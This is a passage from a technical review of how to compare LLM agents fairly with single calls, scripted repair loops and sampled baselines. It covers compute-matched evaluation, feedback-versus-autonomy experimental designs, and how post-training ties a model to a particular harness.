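(1 − p)^(C/c) = exp(−C · [−ln(1 − p)/c]).

The best method is therefore the one with the highest −ln(1 − p)/c. For a single call that costs 10 cents and succeeds 30% of the time, this ratio is 0.357/0.10 = 3.6 per dollar. For an agent run that costs a dollar and succeeds 80% of the time, it is 1.6. The agent run would have to succeed more than 97% of the time to match ten single calls, which also cost a dollar.

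By this rule, a higher success rate does not always justify a higher price. But the rule requires a reliable selector, independent attempts and a value of p for the individual problem. If the single call doesn't include the file that contains the fault, its p may be close to zero, and a larger budget will not raise it.

Other same-model comparisons are less one-sided. In *Improving Constraint Models with LLM Agents*, a single call improved 64 of 150 test instances, the best of five validated calls improved 101, and the agent improved an average of 102.8. Sampling and validation therefore closed almost all of the gap between the single call and the agent. The comparison matched the number of candidates, which is a poor guide to token use because the agent also read its own history and needed a median of six attempts to produce five valid models.

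*CUDABeaver* (2026), a benchmark for debugging programs that run on graphics chips, allowed five calls per task and compared five fresh attempts (resampling) with repeated repair of one attempt. Repair was better for four of seven models, by as much as 9.9 percentage points, and worse for two, by as much as 5.6. *How Many Tries Does It Take?* (2026) found that repair used 11–54% fewer tokens than resampling on HumanEval, but the weakest model, Llama 3.1 8B, solved slightly more problems by resampling (79.9% against 76.8%). A script can run a repair loop, so these results are about how to use several calls, not about autonomy.

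Agents can use repeated sampling too. *Returning to Development States* (2026) gave an agent running Claude Haiku 4.5 five attempts at each of five command-line tasks, with a million tokens per attempt. The agent solved 17 of the 25 attempts when it started afresh up to three times, but only 6 when it started once and then branched from saved states. A fair test should therefore let the agentic arm split its budget into several shorter runs if that works better, just as it lets the single-call arm take several samples.

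### When a baseline can settle the matter

*PACE*, published in November 2026, sets out the most complete rules for such comparisons. The name stands for Parity-Aware Compute Evaluation. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi wrote it for multi-agent systems, in which several model instances exchange messages, but its accounting applies to any two configurations. It records six resources for each arm:

- thinking tokens, which the model writes as reasoning before it answers
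- total tokens, both input and output
- money
- elapsed time
- the number of independent samples
- calls to outside tools and checkers, such as a compiler or a test suite

For each resource, the experimenter states whether the study controlled it, matched it approximately, measured it without matching it, or left it out. Because the six resources can't all be equal, before seeing the results she also declares which ones she will match. *PACE* sorts baseline designs into four categories: a single pass, several samples, a baseline with a matched resource, and a curve of scores at different budgets.

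A comparison can confirm a gain over a baseline only if the baseline used at least as much of every declared resource as the agentic configuration. It can rule out a gain over the best simpler method on the same budget if one baseline scored at least as well while using no more of any declared resource. Any other result is inconclusive.

Suppose the calendar agent fixes 60 bugs at a dollar each, and dollars are the declared resource. If sampled single calls fix 60 bugs for 80 cents each, the agent has no advantage at that budget. If they fix 55 for $1.20 each, the agent has beaten that baseline, though perhaps not the best bounded system someone could build. If they fix 55 for 50 cents each, we don't know how many they would have fixed with the other 50 cents. The rule is attractive because it doesn't require both systems to spend exactly the same amount, which is hard to arrange when an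 agent's cost varies from run to run.

*PACE* also includes a formula for the number of samples that cost as many tokens as a debate. In a debate, K agents answer, read one another's answers and revise, for T rounds. Let a prompt have c tokens and an answer ℓ tokens, so that one sample costs c + ℓ. The debate makes KT calls. In every round after the first, each of the K agents also reads K − 1 messages of ℓ tokens. The total is KT(c + ℓ) + (T − 1)K(K − 1)ℓ tokens, and dividing by the cost of one sample gives

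k = KT + (T − 1)K(K − 1)r, where r = ℓ/(c + ℓ).

With three agents, two rounds, a 600-token prompt and 300-token answers, r is 1/3 and k = 6 + 6/3 = 8. A baseline that votes among three samples, one per agent, would get less than half as many tokens as the debate. With five agents and three rounds, k = 15 + 40/3, or about 28. If each agent rereads every earlier round, k grows with the square of the number of rounds, T, for the same reason that an agent's input grows with the square of the number of steps it takes. The 89 calls in the calendar table come from the same kind of calculation.

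An apparent advantage can disappear when computation is taken into account, as an experiment by Sajjadi Mohammadabadi shows. On 250 MMLU-Pro questions, one pass by the small Llama model scored 40.8%, and a debate among five copies of it scored 56.7%. The debate used as many tokens as about 22 samples, but a vote among only 16 samples scored about 58%. The debate therefore led a single pass by 16 points but trailed the vote by 1.5 points, with a 95% interval from 6.5 points behind to 3.5 ahead.

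*PACE* audits nine published studies. Five of them compare multi-agent systems with both a single pass and a sampled baseline, which gives 318 pairs of comparisons. The multi-agent system beat the single pass in 123 pairs, but 53 of those wins disappeared against the sampled baseline. That count slightly overstates the effect, because only 15 of the 53 wins were clearly larger than noise to begin with. Across the eight studies with sampled or resource-matched baselines, multi-agent systems scored 4.2 points lower on average than those baselines and did not score higher in 74% of comparisons.

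These figures are not estimates of how often multi-agent systems help in general. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi selected the studies without a systematic search, six of the nine are sceptical audits, and one of the nine studies contributes 180 of the 516 configurations. Only 62 of the 474 comparisons with stronger baselines come from software and web-browsing tasks. None of the nine studies controls for elapsed time, so Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's audit can't show whether agents working in parallel reach an answer sooner.

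### Several agents against one

Most of the other budget-matched studies also compare several agents with one. They don't directly compare agents with bounded systems, and some come close to comparing two bounded systems.

*Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (Tran and Kiela, 2026) gives single-agent and multi-agent systems the same budget of thinking tokens on questions that require several facts. The "single agent" is one model call. In the main multi-agent design, a planner splits the question into steps, workers answer them in order with equal shares of the budget, and another call combines the results. The models have no tools, and software passes messages between them, so the multi-agent design resembles a fixed workflow more than an autonomous agent.

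Averaged over four models and two sets of questions, the single call scored 29.0% with a budget of 100 thinking tokens, and the main multi-agent design scored 36.4%. At 500 tokens, the single call scored 39.0% and the multi-agent design 37.6%. At larger budgets, the single call was the best system or statistically tied with the best. Tran and Kiela discount the 100-token result because neither system produced useful reasoning with so few tokens.

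They also found that equal limits don't guarantee equal spending. When Gemini 2.5 models made a single call, their visible thinking stopped well short of the limit, while several calls with the same total limit produced more of it. Asking Gemini to analyse the question's ambiguities before answering often raised its single-call scores. An experimenter should measure how much computation each arm used rather than rely on the limit.

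Tran and Kiela support their result with a theorem from information theory, the data processing inequality. If one agent writes a message based only on the text it has read, the message can't contain more information about the answer than the text did. A single call that reads all the text and uses it perfectly therefore can't do worse than a system that relies on the messages. Tran and Kiela acknowledge that models don't use long texts perfectly. The argument does not cover an agent that opens a file or runs a test, because the agent then learns something that was not in the prompt.

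In *Do More Agents Help?*, Fu, Fang and colleagues (2026) introduce the BenchAgent framework and use it to run six multi-agent workflows and one single-agent controller on GPT-4.1. They ran each configuration three times on ten benchmarks with 3,302 tasks in all. The last column of the table applies the rule from *PACE*, with total tokens as the declared resource.

| Configuration | Accuracy | Tokens relative to the controller | Gain over the controller |
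|---|---|---|---|
| Single controller | 76.7% | 1.00 | |
| EvoAgent | 79.7% | 1.27 | Undetermined |
| ChatEval | 74.9% | 4.34 | Ruled out |
| LLM-Debate | 74.7% | 1.39 | Ruled out |
| Jarvis | 69.3% | 0.36 | Undetermined |
| CAMEL | 68.6% | 0.33 | Undetermined |
| AutoGen | 67.9% | 0.49 | Undetermined |

EvoAgent's lead was consistent across the three runs, but the controller might have matched it with 27% more tokens. About two thirds of the lead came from one benchmark, BBH, a set of reasoning puzzles. Jarvis, which follows a fixed sequence of planning, assigning, executing and answering, instead beat the controller with fewer tokens. In Fu and colleagues' single run of GAIA's 165 assistant tasks, Jarvis scored 46.7% with 332,000 tokens per task, while the controller scored 37.6% with 460,000. *PACE* can confirm a gain made with fewer tokens, though a single run is weak evidence.

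BenchAgent compares an agent with workflows that call the same controller internally, so the workflows also contain an agent that chooses its own steps. Both share a limit of 15 steps for the controller and 10 for its search helper, but this limit applies to each run of the controller, and a workflow may run it many times.

*EvoMAS* compares ways of spending a large budget on the issues in SWE-bench Verified. Its software designs a team of agents for each task by repeatedly changing and testing earlier designs.

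| Model and method | Tokens | Issues solved |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, one agent run | 2.3 million | 33.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, one agent in a longer loop | 29 million | 33.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, best of 6 runs | 24 million | 37.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, best of 10 runs | 40 million | 37.8% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, EvoMAS | 29 million | 42.7% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet, one agent in a longer loop | 31 million | 71.4% |
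| Claude 4.5 Sonnet, EvoMAS | 31 million | 79.1% |

Letting one agent continue for more than twelve times as many tokens didn't improve the score, while using a selector to choose among separate runs added about four points. Hu and colleagues conclude that EvoMAS's lead comes from its structure, not extra computation. In the Claude 3.5 rows, though, the stronger Claude 4 Sonnet designs the teams by default, so the method also benefits from a better model. The Claude 4.5 rows use one model throughout but lack a best-of-N baseline. EvoMAS also carries successful designs from one task to the next, which the other methods can't do. All the rows use agents, so the table can't show how a script would have done with 29 million tokens.

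The largest of these studies is *Capable Language Models Can Outgrow the Benefits of Collaboration* (Kim and colleagues, 2026). By Yang and Shi's account, it covers 260 configurations across nine models and six benchmarks, comparing a single agent with four kinds of team. It found that teams tended to improve results when the single agent scored below about 45% and to worsen them above that. The statistical term behind this threshold was no longer significant under the study's own stricter correction, and Kim and colleagues present the threshold as a practical rule, not a law.

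The study matched the maximum number of iterations and reported equal average reasoning budgets of about 4,800 tokens per trial. Yet the single agent averaged 7.2 turns, compared with 27.7 for the centrally organised team. Yang and Shi found no description of a token limit that the software enforced during each run.

Yang and Shi enforced an output-token limit in their October 2026 study, which compares a single customer-service agent with a team of an orchestrator, a database agent and a policy adviser, all running the same model. They first ran the single agent without a limit on 150 simulated conversations. They then took the 75th percentile of its output tokens per conversation and gave the team four times that amount, shared among its three members. Before each call, the software capped the output at the number of tokens left. When few remained, it prompted the team to wrap up, and when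 fewer remained than a typical call uses, it ended the conversation and scored it as it stood.

The team scored lower than the single agent in 12 of 13 combinations of model and task area, and tied in the other. Conversations that ran out of tokens accounted for 74% of the average gap. Yang and Shi then removed the token limit in the three combinations where the single agent scored lowest. The team matched the single agent in two of them, producing 2.7 and 5.5 times the single agent's typical output, but still scored 10 points lower in the third.

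Yang and Shi matched spending carefully, but the team they tested was flawed. The orchestrator planned without seeing the tool definitions, and the database agent followed exactly only 25% of its orders to change data. Their choice of resource also affects how expensive the team looks. Under the ceiling, the team's typical conversation used 2.8 to 6.1 times as many output tokens as the single agent's, but the whole simulation cost only 1.4 to 3.1 times as much in dollars.

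This literature is good evidence that gains from extra calls can be mistaken for gains from good design, but it can't be used to measure what a model gains from choosing its own steps. A debate follows a schedule that people wrote in advance, so comparing it with a vote compares a fixed workflow with repeated sampling. A multi-agent team like Yang and Shi's chooses its own actions, but so does the single agent it is compared with. *PACE* puts a lone agent in a tool loop in the same class as a batch of independent calls, because neither involves messages between agents. The calendar team wants to measure the difference between those two.

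### One budget or a curve

A comparison at one budget takes relatively little computation and suits a team that knows how much it can spend. But the winner may depend on the budget, just as it can depend on tuning effort. Hu and colleagues increased the token budget on a set of reasoning tasks with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Majority voting peaked at around 360,000 tokens and then declined, so a test at a million tokens would have understated its best performance. A single agent levelled off near 29%, and EvoMAS reached 44.5%.

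A cost-accuracy curve shows each configuration's score at several budgets. To draw one, the experimenter should rerun the tasks under different spending caps rather than sort finished runs by cost, because an agent that is stuck keeps spending. When Bai and colleagues ranked four runs on the same issue by cost, accuracy rose slightly from the cheapest run to the second cheapest and then levelled off. In the expensive runs, the agent repeatedly viewed and edited the same files. A lower cap would not necessarily have helped, since it might also have cut off difficult runs that were about to succeed.

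Kapoor and colleagues add a test for configurations of intermediate cost. Suppose a single call fixes 45 of 100 bugs and costs 10 cents per bug attempted, while the agent fixes 60 and costs a dollar per attempt. Sending a random half of the bugs to each would fix 52.5 on average, at 55 cents per attempt. A script that fixes 50 at that same cost is therefore a poor choice, even though it fixes more than the single call and costs less than the agent.

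As with tuning, testing at three budgets is a workable compromise between testing at one and measuring a full curve. The three budgets are what the bounded system normally costs, what the agent normally costs, and the most the team would pay. The sampled arm should have the same tests as the agent and a selector that is usable in practice. If the agent leads at all three budgets, and the sampled arm cost at least as much as the agent each time, the calendar team can stop attributing the lead to spending.

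## Does the gain come from feedback or from letting the model choose the next step?

Suppose the calendar team has matched tuning and spending, and its agent still fixes more bugs than a single call. Only the agent saw test results and error messages, so the gap could come from that feedback, from letting the model choose the next step, or from both. The distinction matters because a script can also return error messages to the model without letting it choose the next step.

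### Four systems instead of two

A two-by-two design varies feedback and the model's freedom to choose the next step independently, which separates their effects. In the version below, all four systems use the same model and start with the same bug report and preselected files.

| | No feedback during the run | Feedback during the run |
|---|---|---|
| Script orders the steps | The script asks the model to diagnose the fault, write a patch and review it, then submits the patch without running anything | The script runs the tests on each patch and returns the error messages, for up to five rounds |
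| Model chooses the steps | The model writes a complete list of edits and commands, and the harness carries them out without returning any results | The model searches, edits and tests as it likes, reads every result and decides when to stop |

A single call is a one-step script without feedback. Comparing it with an ordinary agent uses only two opposite corners of the table, so feedback and who chooses the next step change together.

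The condition in which the model chooses its steps without seeing any results is awkward to design, since much of the point of choosing a step is to react to the result of the last one. An experimenter can let the model act one step at a time while the harness returns the same neutral line, such as "command completed", after every action. This keeps the loop identical to the agent's, but the model may waste steps looking for results it can't get. Or she can have the model commit to a whole plan in advance, which is closer to something a developer might deploy. If the plan is a program, however, it can contain conditions, such as undoing an edit if the tests fail. The program then reacts to feedback that the model never sees, so the experimenter should report whether she allowed such conditions.

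### Splitting a gap of 20 points

In this invented example, the four systems fix the following shares of the calendar program's bugs:

| | No feedback | Feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Script orders the steps | 40% | 55% |
| Model chooses the steps | 42% | 60% |

The agent leads the script without feedback by 20 points. There are two correct ways to divide this gain between feedback and choice, depending on which the team adds first. If the team adds feedback first, the score rises from 40% to 55%, and letting the model choose its steps then adds 5 points. If the team lets the model choose first, the score rises by only 2 points, and feedback then adds 18.

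They differ because the two ingredients work better together. Let S₀ and S₁ be the script's scores without and with feedback, and M₀ and M₁ the scores when the model chooses. Then

M₁ − S₀ = (S₁ − S₀) + (M₀ − S₀) + (M₁ − S₁ − M₀ + S₀),

or 20 = 15 + 2 + 3. The final term is the interaction, which is the gain that appears only when both ingredients are present. Averaging over the two orders gives 16.5 points for feedback and 3.5 for choice, but that is only a convention for dividing up the interaction.

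The team should base its decision on the step it is considering. If its script already runs the tests and returns the errors, an agent would add 5 points, and the 20-point gap is irrelevant. Measuring the interaction takes far more data. With a different set of 100 bugs in each cell, its standard error would be about 10 points, so the experiment could not distinguish a 3-point interaction from zero. Running all four systems on the same bugs would usually reduce that error.

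### Gains that mix the ingredients

Some of the largest published gains come from tasks with an exact checker. Waugh (2026), in *Pencil Puzzle Bench*, tested models on logic puzzles that have exactly one solution, such as Sudoku. In the single-call arm, the model had to write all its moves at once. In the agentic arm, it could make moves gradually, reset the board and call a checker that showed which rule it had broken and where.

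Claude Opus 4.6, without extended thinking, solved 0.3% of 300 puzzles in a single call and 30.0% of 30 puzzles as an agent. The difference in puzzle sets does not explain the gain, because the agent led by 30.0 points on the 30 puzzles that both configurations attempted. Those 30 puzzles cover only four of the 20 puzzle types.

The cause of those 30 points is harder to identify. Only the agent had the checker and chose its next step. It could also write between moves, which gave it room to reason that this configuration otherwise lacked. When Waugh switched on extended thinking, the single call solved 27.3% of the 300 puzzles without any checker. The agent then led by only 4.8 points, or four puzzles, on the 84 shared puzzles. Much of the original gain may therefore have come from the agent setup making up for the lack of extended thinking.

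Reasoning within a single call does not always replace an agentic loop, as GPT-5.2's results show. At its highest reasoning setting, it solved 20.2% of 84 puzzles in a single call and 56.0% as an agent. Technical failures complicate this comparison. On the full set of 300 puzzles, 35% of its single-call requests failed before returning an answer, apparently because of a time limit on each request, and many agent runs also failed for technical reasons. With reasoning switched off, GPT-5.2 solved one of 300 puzzles in a single call and none of 30 as an agent, so a checker is of little use to a model that can't act on the checker's feedback. All these figures come from single runs.

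On these puzzles, the model already writes a complete plan in the single call, without seeing results, so the two configurations without feedback are almost the same. The comparison lacks a script that runs the checker on the model's list of moves, returns the broken rule and prompts the model for a corrected list. Such a script might produce most of the agent's gain or very little of it.

Giving a model both feedback and the choice of its next step can also lower its score. *Distilling Answer Set Programming Theories from Large Language Models* (2026) compares agents with single calls that have no tools or feedback. Both write logical rules from a few training examples. On GQA, a set of questions about images, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 46.7 in a single call and 97.5 as an agent, while GPT-5 scored 50.2 in a single call and 41.8 as an agent. With 30 examples in the prompt instead of 10, one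 single call to GPT-5 reached 82.5. The extra examples seem to have helped GPT-5 more than the agent loop did, although this is only one sample.

Comparing an agent with a weak script can overstate the value of letting the model choose its next step. Fischer, Meiler and Elgeti (2026), in *MuninAI*, tested a research assistant on 199 questions about scientific papers. The bare model answered 38.7% correctly and the agent 87.4%. A fixed workflow that searched once and pasted the best-matching passages into the prompt did worse than the bare model with all three models they tried. They say the difference between these baselines and the full system isolates the contribution of the agent's loop. But the agent also had 45 tools and could read whole papers, and internet access alone raised accuracy by 17 to 21 points on the same questions. A script that reads the full text of the top few papers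 would be a much fairer comparison.

Even the presence of tools can change what a model does. *Same Biology, Different Scores* introduces DISSECT, a set of nine biosecurity tasks that includes two pairs with the same scientific content, where only one task in each pair requires the model to run code. Some models that scored near the maximum without code scored near the minimum when they had to run it, and the ranking of models could change. Some also refused tasks only when a tool interface was present. The evidence is preliminary because there are only two pairs, and requiring code changes the task as well as the configuration. Still, an experimenter who adds tools to supply feedback should count refusals separately, or she may mistake them for a failure to use the feedback.

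### Knowledge first, then execution

Ji and Boriskina (2026), in *PHITSBench*, separate the information a model has at the start from the feedback it gets during the run. PHITS is a program that simulates how radiation travels through matter. In the hardest part of the benchmark, the model must write a complete PHITS input file from a description in ordinary language. A file counts as correct if it runs and its results closely match a reference simulation. The table gives the results for GPT-5.4 on 86 such tasks.

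| Configuration | Tasks solved | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|
| Single call, no documents | 0 | $0.01 |
| Single call with the PHITS manual | 28 | $0.18 |
| Single call with the manual and a catalogue of PHITS's rules | 49 | $0.20 |
| The same single call with more reasoning effort | 52 | Not reported |
| Custom agent system with both documents and PHITS itself | 57 | $0.13 |
| Codex with both documents and PHITS itself | 63 | $0.82 |

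Knowledge made by far the largest difference, raising the number of tasks the single call solved from 0 to 49. Codex solved 14 more, but it used the highest reasoning setting, while the single calls in the first three rows used a medium one. Its lead over the single call that reasoned more was 11 tasks.

As in the invented example, how the gain is split between the documents and execution depends on which is added first. Ji and Boriskina added the documents first and never gave an agent PHITS without them. An agent might learn some of the rules from error messages, in which case more of the gain would be attributed to execution if it were added first.

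The feedback mainly helped the model produce files that ran. In 23 of the 37 tasks that the single call with both documents failed, the file did not run properly, and in the other 14 it ran but gave the wrong results. The custom agent system failed 29 tasks, four because the file did not run properly and 25 because the results were wrong. PHITS reports an error when a file is malformed, but it runs normally when a well-formed file calculates the wrong quantity. The agent system solved 12 tasks that the single call had failed, but its repairs broke four that the single call had solved, for a net gain of eight.

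Ji and Boriskina attribute the improvement mainly to running PHITS and revising the file, which is plausible. But both agentic systems also had some freedom to choose their steps, so the experiment does not separate the effect of feedback from the effect of choice. The custom system is close to a scripted repair loop, because it writes, checks, runs and repairs a file at most five times, but a manager model decides which tool to use. It also differs from Codex in its reasoning settings and its access to the documents, so the six-task gap between them does not measure the effect of more freedom to choose steps.

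A true scripted repair loop would run PHITS on every file, return the error to the model and ask for a correction. Comparing it with an agent that receives the same kinds of errors would show how much the agent gains from choosing its own steps. The same control would help explain the agent's lead in Xie and colleagues' study of test inputs.

But it can't make the feedback identical, because two systems that write different files get different errors, and an agent can create feedback that nobody scripted. On the calendar bug, an agent might print the date at each stage of a calculation to find where 29 February goes wrong. If that output leads to the fix, the gain comes from both the feedback and the freedom to choose the next step, because the model got the feedback by choosing to print the dates.

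### The same loop with different feedback

An experimenter can instead keep the agent's loop and change only what the tools return. Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026) did this in *Don't Blindly Trust It* with agents that search for answers to HotpotQA questions. They kept the prompt, the available actions and the eight-step limit the same, but varied whether the search tool returned faithful evidence, no evidence, or passages from the wrong pages. They scored the answers with F1, which measures the word overlap between the model's answer and the correct one on a scale from 0 to 100.

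| Model | No evidence | Faithful evidence | Misleading evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 52.7 | 65.8 | 2.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 22.3 | 44.8 | 4.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2.9 | 39.1 | 0.1 |

Faithful evidence raised Qwen's score by 22.5 points. This is a clean estimate of the effect of feedback when the model chooses its steps (the bottom row of the two-by-two table). The experiment had no arm with scripted steps, so it doesn't measure the effect of letting the model choose them.

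Giving an agent misleading evidence shows that it relies on feedback, but overstates how much the feedback helps, which is better measured by removing it. Misleading passages lowered Qwen's score by 40.1 points, but 17.6 of those points were harm from the passages themselves rather than the loss of correct feedback. The damage also depended on whether the agent could recover. Qwen scored 39.1 when only the first search returned a misleading passage and later searches worked normally. False feedback was also worse than none in a small calculator test, where Qwen solved 83% of arithmetic problems with correct results, 52% with no results and 14% with false results.

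Removing evidence also has a weakness as a test, because Llama's score of 2.9 without evidence seems too low to reflect everything the model knows. Llama may have kept searching until it ran out of steps instead of answering from memory. Running an ordinary single call on the same questions would help to check this. The models are old by current standards, and newer ones may cope better with missing or false evidence.

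After a failed action, the model's next input usually contains both the error message and the text of the failed action, and an experiment can separate their effects. Gumaan (2026), in *Feedback That Backfires*, kept the failed action in the input and followed it with a failure message, a success message or a neutral acknowledgement. After a recorded failure, the probability that the model would repeat the failed action, out of four candidates, rose from 0.06 to 0.54. The text of the action accounted for 83% of the underlying effect, and the error message accounted for little of it. Replacing the action with a description of what went wrong removed 76% of the effect.

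Gumaan's six models have at most 1.7 billion parameters, so these numbers probably don't carry over to leading models. The method is still useful for the two-by-two design. If the agent's harness keeps every failed command in the input while the script returns only the latest error, the agent and script arms differ in more than how the steps are chosen.

### Replaying the evidence to a fresh call

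Replay tests whether an agent's value lies in the evidence it found or in how it used that evidence. The experimenter gives everything the agent read, without the agent's own notes, to one new call of the same model. If the new call does as well, the agent was no longer needed once it had gathered the evidence.

Diehl and Lim (2026), in *Evidence-Inference Reconstruction*, found that a fresh call to the model can answer better than the agent that collected the evidence. Their agents searched 5.23 million Wikipedia introductions for answers to 1,000 HotpotQA questions. A fresh call given only the question and the collected text beat the agent's own answer by 21.20 F1 points with GPT-4.1 Mini and by 6.88 with Claude Haiku 4.5. The agents had often found the right evidence but drawn the wrong conclusion. Part of the gain may also come from runs in which the agent used up its turns without answering,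 because the fresh call answered those too.

This does not show that a script could have found the same evidence, since the model chose what to search for and read. Diehl and Lim's tests on smaller collections offer some evidence on this. Each question came with 10 or 20 paragraphs, and one bounded arm put all of them into a single call. It beat an ordinary step-by-step agent in all six combinations of model and question set, by about 8 to 27 F1 points. But the agent had only six turns and often gave answers in a format that the software could not read, so the gap overstates how much letting the model choose lowered the score.

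Diehl and Lim's own method is a better test of whether letting the model choose helps, because it also answers from a fresh call but lets the model decide which paragraphs to read. Compared with the single call that got everything, it scored about 6 points higher on one question set with both models and 3 points lower in one other combination of model and question set. The remaining three differences were inconclusive. Choosing what to read added little when everything fitted into the prompt, but millions of paragraphs or a repository of several thousand files can't all be pasted in.

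### Changing how freely the model can react

Otani, Bhutani and colleagues (2026), in *Do Agents Need to Plan Step-by-Step?*, came close to testing a model that chooses its own steps without feedback. In one arm, the model wrote all its tool calls in advance, using placeholders for results it had not yet seen. In the other, it chose one call at a time after reading the previous result. Both arms used the same tools, the same worked examples and nearly identical prompts. The tasks were questions answerable from databases or Wikipedia.

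Across 20 combinations of model and question set, the step-by-step arm scored higher in nine and lower in 11. The differences ranged from 17.2 points worse to 9.8 points better, and the step-by-step arm typically used two to three times as many input tokens. Its largest losses were with Gemini 3 Flash, which often repeated a failed call with identical arguments. On one question set, Gemini 3 Flash repeated at least one call in 35.8% of cases when working step by step and in none when it planned ahead.

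The planning arm still gave the model some feedback, because it could see the results and write a new plan whenever a call failed. The experiment therefore shows that seeing every result added little when the model could already see the failures. Otani and colleagues expect step-by-step work to be more useful in exploratory tasks. Finding an unknown fault in a large repository is one such task, because the first few results determine where to look next.

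*ControlScope* (Ning, Li and colleagues, 2026) varies how much the model may change partway through a task. The model first writes a program that makes a series of tool calls. While the program runs, another call to the same model can review the results so far. In one condition, the program continues unchanged. In a second, the reviewer may edit the data in the next tool call, and in a third, it may also replace the rest of the program. The table gives the number of tasks solved, listing each run separately where there were several.

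| Tasks | No revision | Edit the next call | Replace the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 file tasks, reasoning reviewer | 13 | 13, 14, 14 | 15, 16, 15 |
| 20 file tasks, fast reviewer | 13 | 13, 13, 13, 11 | 12, 13, 10, 13 |
| 585 tasks in simulated apps (AppWorld) | 414 | 413 | 416 |
| 87 simulated household tasks | 85 | 86 | 87 |
| 134 other household tasks, fast reviewer | 134 | 134 | 127 |

More freedom helped on the file tasks when the reviewer reasoned at length, but not when it answered quickly. On AppWorld it made almost no difference. All the configurations compared were agents. Even when nobody could revise a running program, the model saw the results after each block of code finished and wrote the next one, so the small differences don't show that a script written by people would have done as well.

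A reviewer that is free to keep revising can also interrupt a repair that would have worked. In two failed runs of a file-sorting task, the reviewer replaced the program 71 and 62 times. When Ning and colleagues let each replacement run without further revision, 49 of the 71 and 46 of the 62 achieved the goal. However, keeping only the first revision did not help in general. Among 23 runs with replacements, it solved 11 tasks, compared with 14 when reviews continued.

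A smaller test by Ning and colleagues varies the feedback while keeping the reviewer's permission the same. In each of 17 cases, a reviewer could replace the rest of the program once, either with or without seeing the latest results. Each version solved 12 cases. The reviewer replaced the rest of the program nine times when it saw the results and three times when it did not, so the feedback changed its behaviour without improving the total. With only 17 cases and one review in each, the test could easily miss a moderate benefit. The reviewer without the latest results could still read the earlier history.

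### How much of the design researchers have completed

The next table places the main experiments in the four cells. It includes *CUDABeaver*, which covers the scripted side by comparing fresh attempts with repair loops.

| Experiment | Script, no feedback | Script with feedback | Model chooses, no feedback | Model chooses, with feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waugh | Single call | | The same single call, as a full plan | Agent with checker |
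| Ji and Boriskina | Single call | | | Agents that run PHITS |
| Fischer and colleagues | Single call | One search, then an answer | | Agent with many more tools |
| *CUDABeaver* | Fresh attempts | Repair loop | | |
| Zhang and colleagues (*Don't Blindly Trust It*) | | | Loop with no evidence | Loop with faithful evidence |
| Otani and colleagues | | | Full plan, revised after failures | Step by step |
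| Ning and colleagues | | | Latest results hidden for one review | Latest results shown |

None of the studies reviewed here tests all four cells with the same model, tasks and tools. Combining cells from different studies would bring back the differences the design is meant to remove.

In *Loop Engineering*, Lulla, Nersesyan and colleagues (2026) propose the most ambitious plan, a coding experiment with eight conditions. It would cross an explicit goal, feedback from a program that checks code for likely faults, and the way the harness answers the agent's requests for decisions. They have not yet run it, and it won't complete the two-by-two design because the agent chooses the steps in all eight conditions and can always write and run its own tests. The quickest way to complete the design may be to add a scripted repair loop, the only missing arm, to Pencil Puzzle Bench, which already has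 an exact checker.

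## Is it still the same model if it was trained to work as an agent?

A scripted repair loop would complete the two-by-two design, but all four cells would still use a model already trained for a particular way of working. Even if the calendar team matched prompts, spending and feedback, its agent could fix more bugs than its script because the model had been trained to do the agent's job and not the script's.

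A developer first trains a model to predict the next word in a large collection of text. All later training is called post-training, and it teaches the model to answer questions, follow instructions and use tools. If every arm of the comparison uses the same weights, the post-training is the same too, but it may still favor one arm over another.

### How a harness gets into the weights

Yu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *OpenForge RL*, trained a model inside the harnesses that people use. They started with Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking, whose weights anyone can download, and had it imitate 892 successful runs by a stronger model on everyday tasks such as reading email and updating helpdesk tickets. They then used reinforcement learning on 343 tasks, which works as follows:

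1. The training software starts eight copies of a task, each in its own isolated environment with the harness installed.
2. The harness runs as usual, but its model calls go through a relay program. The relay passes them to the model in training and records every input and response.
3. A checker scores each finished run, typically 1 for success and 0 for failure.
4. The software compares each run with the others in its group. If two of the eight succeed, the average is 0.25, so each success gets an advantage of 0.75 and each failure gets −0.25.
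5. The software adjusts the weights so that the responses in runs with a positive advantage become more probable and those in the other runs less probable. It then repeats the process with the updated model.

Each adjustment changes π(a | c), the probability of a response to an input, and the harness's context builder C produced all of those inputs. The model was therefore trained on one harness's tool names, error messages and history format. A script may give the same model inputs unlike any in this training.

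The reward can also cover working habits. *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (KwaiKAT Team, 2026) describes penalties for malformed tool calls and for making too many at once, and partial credit for failed runs that found the right files. These habits are useful to an agent but not in a single model call.

Developers do a lot of this training. According to *MiMo-V2.6* (Xiaomi, 2026), reinforcement learning for the larger of two new models cost $2.6 million, and each update used about 25,000 runs.

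### Three kinds of overfitting

A model overfits to a harness when it learns how to solve tasks under that harness's conventions rather than how to solve them in general. The KAT-Coder report lists three kinds:

- **Format overfitting:** the model gets used to one way of writing tool calls, and more of its calls become unreadable to the software when the format changes.
- **Context-structure overfitting:** the model relies on the order in which the harness arranges the history, and does worse when another harness rearranges it.
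- **Control-flow overfitting:** the model relies on the harness to tell it when to reflect or stop, and plans badly without those prompts.

A single call differs from the training harness in having no tool calls, history or later turns. Control-flow overfitting could still favour a script over an agent, however. If the training harness always prompted the model to review its patch, the model might do better in a script that gives the same prompt than as an agent that has to start the review unprompted.

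An experiment with small models shows how severe format overfitting can be. Kim, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *The Interplay of Harness Design and Post-Training in LLM Agents*, trained Qwen2.5 models on simulated household chores, such as heating a mug and putting it on a table. They then renamed the 13 tools and merged them into five, without changing what the tools could do. One 7-billion-parameter model, trained in a harness that described each tool in one line, solved 2.7% of the tasks after the change, compared with 13.5% for the same model without this training.

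Training in a more detailed harness reduced the damage. With another training algorithm, the model trained in the sparse harness wrote 81% of its calls in an invalid format after the change, often inventing tool names, and its score fell by 48 points. The model trained in a harness with full tool descriptions and a list of currently valid actions wrote 96% of its calls correctly, and its score fell by 17 points.

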